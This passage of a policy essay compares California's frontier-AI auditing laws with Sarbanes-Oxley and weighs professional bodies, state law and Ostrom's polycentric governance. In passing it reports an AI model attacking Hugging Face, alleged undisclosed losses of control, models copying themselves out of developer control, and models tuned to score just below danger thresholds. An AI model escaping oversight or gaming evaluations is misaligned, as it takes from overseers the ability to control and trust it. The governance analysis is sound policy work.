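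Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It put the auditors of public companies under a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the SEC supervises and public companies finance through a compulsory levy. The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes misconduct. The act also restricted auditors' dealings with their clients. California's rules cover some of the same ground:

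| Source of pressure | Auditors of public companies since 2002 | AI auditors in California |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays the auditor | Independent directors choose the auditor, and the company pays | The company may choose and pay. SB 813 forbids verification organisations to accept fees that depend on the result |
| The auditor sells other services | The law bans most kinds of consulting for audit clients | AB 1405 forbids interests likely to impair objectivity, and audits of the auditor's own work |
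| The auditor hopes for a job with the client | A firm cannot audit a company whose senior finance officers worked on its audit in the past year | Auditors cannot seek or accept a job with the company during the audit |
| The auditor becomes too close to the client | The partner in charge must change every five years | The official digest of AB 1405 lists no similar rule |
| Nobody checks the auditor | The board inspects the largest firms every year | The agency may investigate alleged violations |

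AB 1405 does much more to address an auditor's past work for a company than the income she might later earn from it. A person cannot leave OpenAI's safety team and audit her own work a month later. But the law does not stop an auditor from hoping the company will hire her firm again next year, or from looking for a job there the day after she signs the report. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before working for a company they had audited, but legislators removed that requirement.

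Copying Sarbanes-Oxley would not completely solve the problem, because clients would still pay their auditors. The oversight board the law created found in its 2023 inspections that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in nearly half of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so this figure overstates how common bad auditing is. Still, two decades of inspections have not eliminated failures, though they have made them easier to find.

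Another idea in California's November report, that state officials could assign auditors to companies, has better evidence behind it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

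The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of random assignment. It is also easier for a second inspector to remeasure a factory's smoke than an AI model's dangerous abilities. Even so, auditors became much more honest once their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory. California could use the same design for frontier developers by charging each one a fee and choosing its auditor.

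### Are there enough competent auditors?

Few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies that build these models. Developers can pay more than an audit firm or a non-profit, so they can hire away the best auditors. METR's investigation suggests that computing costs could be a further obstacle. Its investigators also relied on an OpenAI model from the same family as the one that had attacked Hugging Face, which is a concern because they were examining OpenAI.

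But much of the work does not require rare expertise. A computer security specialist could check whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet, which Anthropic's was not. An accountant could compare a company's internal list of incidents with the reports it sent to the state. If California's allegations against OpenAI are accurate, that comparison could have exposed the company's most serious omissions without anyone testing a model.

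Requiring audits would create steady demand for the harder work, and people might train for a career that now barely exists. More funding would also help. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool, so that evaluators do not depend on any single developer. California's November report recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to help finance a public computing service called CalCompute. If auditors could run their tests there, they would depend less on developers. But the surcharge would make voluntary audits more expensive, so it makes more sense once audits are compulsory.

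Recruiting auditors will still take years, and frontier models are improving faster than that. This is a good reason to begin with audits of security and incident reporting, which people can already do. Legislators would be wrong to treat the results as a judgment that the model itself is safe.

### What would they audit against?

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed what those are for frontier AI. Existing international standards mostly cover how a company manages AI and contain little about how dangerous a model may be before the company has to stop. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions.

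Auditors can avoid part of this problem by checking a company against its own published framework. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February 2026, outsiders had to argue from public documents. An auditor could have examined the safeguards and questioned the staff who made the decision. But this kind of audit only shows whether a company kept its promises, so a developer that promised little could easily pass.

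Another reply is that standards can develop along with the audits. American accounting standards became much more detailed after Congress made audits compulsory. Anthropic argued similarly in 2024 that the way to learn what a testing regime should require was to build a prototype. This argument is persuasive for harms that happen often enough to learn from. For an existential catastrophe, auditors would have to learn from near misses, and they could do so only if developers disclosed them.

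Companies can also design around detailed standards, as Enron did. Accounting rules at the time let a company keep certain partnerships off its books if outsiders provided at least 3% of their capital, and Enron structured partnerships to meet that number. A developer could similarly train a model to score just below a published threshold for dangerous abilities. Auditors would need to keep some tests secret, as Hassabis proposed, and have the authority to object when a company meets the letter of a standard but is plainly acting dangerously.

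Under the proposal in California's November report, the state would set the standards and private organisations would design the tests, which is a sensible division of work. The state would have to decide how much risk its residents should bear, as the Cambridge review board had to in 1976, and neither SB 53 nor the two auditing laws specifies an acceptable level.

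## The cases compared on legitimacy, coordination and effectiveness

The institutions in the seven cases range from state legislatures, which can fine the companies training frontier models, to a doctors' campaign, which could not bind anyone.

| Case | Source of authority | Who was bound | Sanction | Public backstop | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Medical knowledge and public trust | Nobody | None | None | Some influence on the Soviet pause in nuclear tests; none visible on AI developers |
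| Geneticists and the city of Cambridge | Scientists' standing, then research funding; in Cambridge, the city council | Academic researchers; in Cambridge, every laboratory | Disapproval, then loss of grants; in Cambridge, fines and closure | NIH; the city | Researchers postponed experiments and took more precautions, but there may have been no disaster to prevent |
| Computing's professional bodies and AI staff | Members' consent; employers' need for skilled staff | Members only | Expulsion; refusal to work | None | No measurable effect of ACM's code in an experiment; a few concessions to staff |
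| US engineers' society | Members' consent | About 69,000 members | Discipline under the society's code | None; the Justice Department sued to end the rule | Less price competition until the courts intervened; no proof of safer buildings |
| Proposed industry body | Agreement between companies | Companies that join | None announced | None yet | None, since it has not launched |
| US states | Elected legislatures | Frontier developers | Fines | State attorneys general | More consistent safety documents; no clear change in the models |
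| California's AI auditors | State law | Auditors, from 2029 | Removal from the register | A state agency and the attorney general | None yet |

These cases are too few and too varied for statistical analysis, and they are not a random sample. Asilomar is famous because scientists complied, whereas historians have little reason to study professional warnings that everyone ignored. The comparison is more useful for examining what gave the successful institutions their power and whether frontier AI has anything similar.

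### Three meanings of government failure

People who say that governments have failed on AI may mean that governments cannot regulate it, have neglected it, or have considered regulating it and decided not to. What a lower-level institution may do in response depends on which of these is true.

An institution that steps in when a government cannot act overrules nobody's decision. But some constitutions make action difficult on purpose. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) observes in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that democracies guard against abuses of power partly by giving more people a veto, and that more vetoes make problems harder to solve. A US federal law on AI has to pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the president's signature. People who value those obstacles must expect some deadlock. But deadlock does not mean Congress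 has decided that AI needs no rules, and the Constitution lets states legislate until Congress preempts them.

Neglect is a more serious charge, because it implies that the government had a duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against irreversible harm. In their view, neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI directly addresses extinction. The argument is ambitious, since they acknowledge that lawyers still debate what exactly the principle requires. Even if they are right, the duty falls on states, so a government's neglect only strengthens a medical association's case for demanding that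 the government act.

The hardest case is a government that hears the evidence, concludes that the benefits of faster progress outweigh the danger, and decides not to regulate developers. Its supporters can say that voters chose this government and can remove it, whereas only engineers chose the leaders of an engineering association. An association that imposed restraint anyway would be overriding a democratic decision because it disliked the result.

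This objection applies when a private body compels people, but not when its members persuade others or refuse to take part. A government that leaves developers free to build a model also leaves engineers free to turn down the work and doctors free to warn against it, and neither group overrules anybody by doing so. But a private body that wants to force outsiders to comply cannot claim to be filling a gap, because the government left them free on purpose.

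States are in a different position because they have their own voters and constitutional powers, so California does not need to prove that the federal government has failed.

Even a government's considered decision may not last. According to Axios, the Trump administration took a laissez-faire approach to AI until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. In June, the administration froze the company's most powerful models. A decision also deserves less deference if the public lacked important facts when the government made it. That would apply here if OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public, as California alleges.

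Critics of a national decision can add that many of the people at risk had no vote. An existential catastrophe would kill people in countries with no frontier developer and could prevent future generations from existing, so a national majority cannot claim to have accepted the risk for them. This weakens the majority's claim but gives no one else authority, since foreigners and future people did not elect ACM's leaders or California's legislators either. Scharpf notes that majority rule is legitimate only within a political community, and that not every group of people forms one.

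People without a vote might also disagree with each other. A patient abroad may want the drugs that faster AI could discover. Later generations can still use a drug that arrives ten years late, but only if no catastrophe prevents them from being born. The argument that these people have no vote therefore supports steps that keep options open, such as disclosing incidents or delaying a risky test, better than it supports a permanent ban.

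### Authority from consent and from results

Scharpf defines legitimacy by its effect, which is that people feel obliged to obey a rule even when it goes against their interests and they could easily escape punishment. The more a rule goes against their interests, the more justification it needs. In modern democracies the justification can come from consent, because government responds to what people want (input legitimacy), or from results, because government solves problems they share (output legitimacy). Scharpf argues that plenty of one cannot fully make up for a lack of the other.

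State legislatures and the Cambridge council could claim the consent of the people they governed. Professional bodies have only their members' consent, so they must justify rules for anyone else by arguing that experts' rules would produce better results. Independent central banks hold great power on a similar basis. But elected politicians gave most of those banks their purposes and can take away their independence, whereas no legislature could do that to the body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning.

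An institution that manages existential risk has an unusually hard time earning authority from its results, because nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented. It could more easily earn trust through its procedures, which outsiders can judge long before they can judge its results. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* treats procedures as a separate source of legitimacy, called "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. The Cambridge review board, which heard scientists argue both sides, would do well by this standard, but three companies negotiating in private would not.

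### When one developer stays out

Even a legitimate body may fail to include everyone whose participation matters. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose six developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a given year. The chance that all six avoid one is 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 94.1%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9%.

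Five developers then join a body whose rules cut each one's chance to 0.2%. The total chance falls to 1 − (0.998<sup>5</sup> × 0.99), or about 2.0%, and half of that comes from the developer that did not join. That developer's own chance may rise if customers, staff and investors move to it to avoid the rules, and a rise to about 4.9% would cancel the body's entire reduction in the total chance.

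| Situation | Each of the five members | Sixth developer | Total yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No body exists | 1% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Five join and no work moves | 0.2% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Five join and some work moves | 0.2% | 3% | 4.0% |
| Five join and nearly all the risk moves | 0.2% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| Five join and the sixth copies some of their safeguards | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If nothing changed for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 45% without the body and 18% with it, provided no work moved to the sixth developer. The members' combined yearly risk would fall by about 4 percentage points, and the sixth developer's would have to rise by 3.9 points to cancel the gain. Nearly all the dangerous work would have to move for that to happen if the sixth developer handled it as carefully as the members did. If it were twice as careless, about half would be enough.

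The calculation assumes that the developers' failures are independent, so a catastrophe at one does not change the chance of a catastrophe at another. At the opposite extreme, all six would use the same flawed method and fail together. The total chance would then start at only 1%, but it would still be 1% after five had joined, because the sixth would fail as often as before. The more the failures share a cause, the less a body gains by covering only some developers. However, a shared cause also means that a near miss at one company is a warning to the others, if they hear about it.

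Another assumption, that every catastrophe does equal harm, is reasonable for extinction but not for smaller disasters. If the sixth developer had weaker models whose worst accident would kill a tenth as many people, moving work there could save lives even if accidents remained just as likely.

In the example, all six developers also start with the same yearly chance, but the one that refuses to join may well be the most reckless. If its chance were 5% from the beginning, the body would reduce the total only from about 9.7% to 5.9%.

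### Ostrom's case for many centres of authority

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, was more optimistic about incomplete coverage. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) cited field studies and laboratory experiments in which a surprising number of small and medium-sized groups cooperated. This contradicted the conventional theory of collective action, in which people make sacrifices for a shared benefit only if an outside authority forces them to, because each does better by leaving the sacrifices to others. She proposed tackling climate change through a polycentric system, one with many formally independent centres of decision-making.

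Ostrom's confidence came partly from research on American policing. She and her colleagues never found a large police department that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area at providing direct services to citizens. Critics had assumed that cities with many small departments must be badly run.

She did not expect cooperation everywhere. Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, listed four conditions that make it likely:

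1. Many of those affected agree that behaviour must change and feel jointly responsible for the outcome.
2. They have reliable and frequent information about the problem.
3. They know who else has agreed to change, and that someone is monitoring their own compliance.
4. At least some of them communicate with each other.

Frontier AI meets Ostrom's condition on communication, since the leading American companies have been discussing safety for months. Agreement is partial, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support some coordination on safety but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not. Information will remain poor as long as developers decide which incidents to disclose. Monitoring by outside assessors has only just begun, and OpenAI controls their access. Better reporting and inspection could improve information and monitoring without a global treaty, so Ostrom's conditions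 are a useful guide to what lower-level institutions should work on first.

Ostrom stressed that cutting emissions often benefits the people who do it, for example through lower heating bills or cleaner city air. Reducing AI risk mostly lacks such private benefits. Securing test environments is an exception, because it protects the developer from lawsuits and embarrassment. Postponing a profitable model benefits the developer much less, so Ostrom's argument is stronger for security measures than for a pause.

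She acknowledged that polycentric systems have their own failures, including free riding, the movement of polluting work to places with weaker rules, and inconsistent rules. Amodei and Hassabis disagree about who should test frontier models, but both want the United States, rather than a patchwork of states, to set the terms, according to Axios.

Two problems Ostrom described in carbon markets could easily recur in AI auditing. One study of 93 randomly chosen projects found that in most of them, the consultants who approved carbon credits lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case. Some refrigerant manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product as from the refrigerants themselves, and some apparently produced the gas mainly to collect the credits. An AI company that gained legal protection by passing audits would have a similar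 incentive to focus on passing them rather than on safety.

Later researchers disagree about how well Ostrom's approach works. Morrison et al. (2017) recount the criticism that its supporters rely on untested assumptions about how new policies spread and perform. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* defends the approach and lists six advantages, including resilience and learning from each other's experiments. Learning is a smaller advantage when one failed experiment could be fatal, though regulators can still compare how well different reporting rules work. Ostrom wrote that polycentric systems are "not a panacea" and that an international treaty was still needed. Her work supports acting locally while governments negotiate, but it gives no reason to stop asking them for a treaty.

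### The coordination gap

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI. Frontier developers have policies for preventing disasters, with tests that trigger extra safeguards, but each policy applies only within one company. Mengesha argues that the policies contain little about how developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, there is no agreed response to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is.

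The Hugging Face intrusion, though less serious, illustrates the gap, since the victim did not know at first whose agent had broken in.

Mengesha attributes the gap mainly to incentives. A company that keeps staff on standby or agrees in advance to slow down bears the cost itself, while the benefits go to everyone. Vague plans also preserve its bargaining power with regulators and rivals. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still, and AI developers have no agreed threshold for catastrophe. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know where the threshold lay stopped investing enough to avoid catastrophe, even though they preferred to cooperate.

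The paper's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work like this:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. Companies and government agencies file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and conflicts, and suggests improvements.
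4. Participants practise their responses, and the panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Governments could reward good plans with contracts or access to public computing power. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha thinks a basic version could begin with willing participants in one country or sector, as long as registries used compatible procedures.

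Nobody has tested the registry, and Mengesha warns that companies might file plans they do not intend to follow. It also requires a public authority, though that could be a state agency such as California's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives developers' confidential risk summaries. A registry would be most valuable if a loss of control developed slowly enough for people to respond, since most of the plans would be useless if it happened within minutes.

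### Does success depend on a public backstop?

Where private rules changed what people did, a public authority usually had some power over those people as well. Geneticists depended on public grants, and INPO relied on a federal commission that could close a nuclear plant. But governments may prefer to support schemes that would have worked anyway, so this pattern alone does not prove that public authority made the rules effective.

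Studies of larger numbers of companies provide better evidence. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. The second finding suggests that threats can weaken a sincere wish to comply. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace enforcement.

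*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a separate study by Toffel and Short, also found a similar divide. It reports that plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution and received less scrutiny from regulators. Both effects were strong among plants with clean records, but there was no such evidence for plants with bad records. Self-regulation may therefore work best on the AI developers that cause the least concern.

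The backstop may also work indirectly. Toffel, Short and Ouellet analysed 31,915 audits of working conditions at 14,922 workplaces in 43 countries, where buyers had imposed private codes of conduct. Workplaces complied best in countries that had made binding commitments to protect workers and had a free press and active campaign groups. All three studies concern pollution or labour, where inspectors knew what a violation looked like, and an AI regulator would first have to learn how to recognise one.

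There are counterexamples. Many of the groups that Ostrom studied managed shared resources without waiting for an outside authority. The 1974 moratorium held without a law, although scientists knew that public funders were watching. OpenAI dropped its agreements barring criticism of the company after they became public. In each of these examples, people could see whether others were complying, and complying required a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a main product. No private institution in the seven cases persuaded competing companies to make a sacrifice that large and keep making it.

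Companies as well as public authorities can apply pressure. Insurers helped to discipline nuclear operators, and cloud providers could do the same to AI developers, although a rival might accept a developer that one provider refused.

### Does private action displace law or prepare the way for it?

A voluntary scheme could do harm if it convinced people that they no longer needed a law. Egorov and Harstad (2017) studied this with a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. When no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts, and this self-regulation benefits activists. It benefits companies and harms activists when a regulator is active, because companies then use it to forestall public regulation. If AI politics works similarly, developers' voluntary promises deserve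 the most suspicion when legislators are close to acting.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found evidence of displacement in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Participants said how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then read about voluntary measures by companies and answered again. Even modest measures reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, especially when every company in the industry took part.

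The number of companies that acted mattered more than how much each did. Malhotra (2019) described simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a weak commitment, and 4% when it made a strong one.

Later experiments cast doubt on the size of this effect. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested real corporate campaigns on more than 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for bottle deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, which lowered their support, but they also thought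 the company was less likely to oppose a law, which raised it.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide commitment and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points. Two experiments in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* suggest that an announced change in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. Together, these results make large displacement among the general public unlikely. They are less reassuring about officials, whom Malhotra and colleagues tested but Kim and colleagues did not.

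Bakan (2015) argues that voluntary schemes spread from the 1980s as law did less to protect people from corporate harm. The schemes may have weakened the law, or companies and campaigners may have used them to fill a gap that politicians had already created.

Voluntary rules have sometimes helped legislators by giving them a tested text to copy. States turned the mechanical engineers' boiler code into law, Cambridge extended NIH's guidelines to private laboratories, and California required developers to follow the kind of safety framework that many had already published. Geneticists who had accepted guidelines, however, lobbied against a federal statute. Hassabis's proposal has had both kinds of influence. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design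 an AI Regulator*. But the White House later left the companies to agree on standards first.

The White House accord is a current test of the worry about displacement. It covers most of the leading American developers but has few enforceable requirements, and Malhotra's results suggest that this combination would reduce support for law with the least burden on developers. The November elections and Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act suggest that the accord has not ended the demand for legislation, although nobody knows how strong that demand would have been without it. The evidence of displacement would be clearer if members of Congress cited the accord as their reason for voting against the act.
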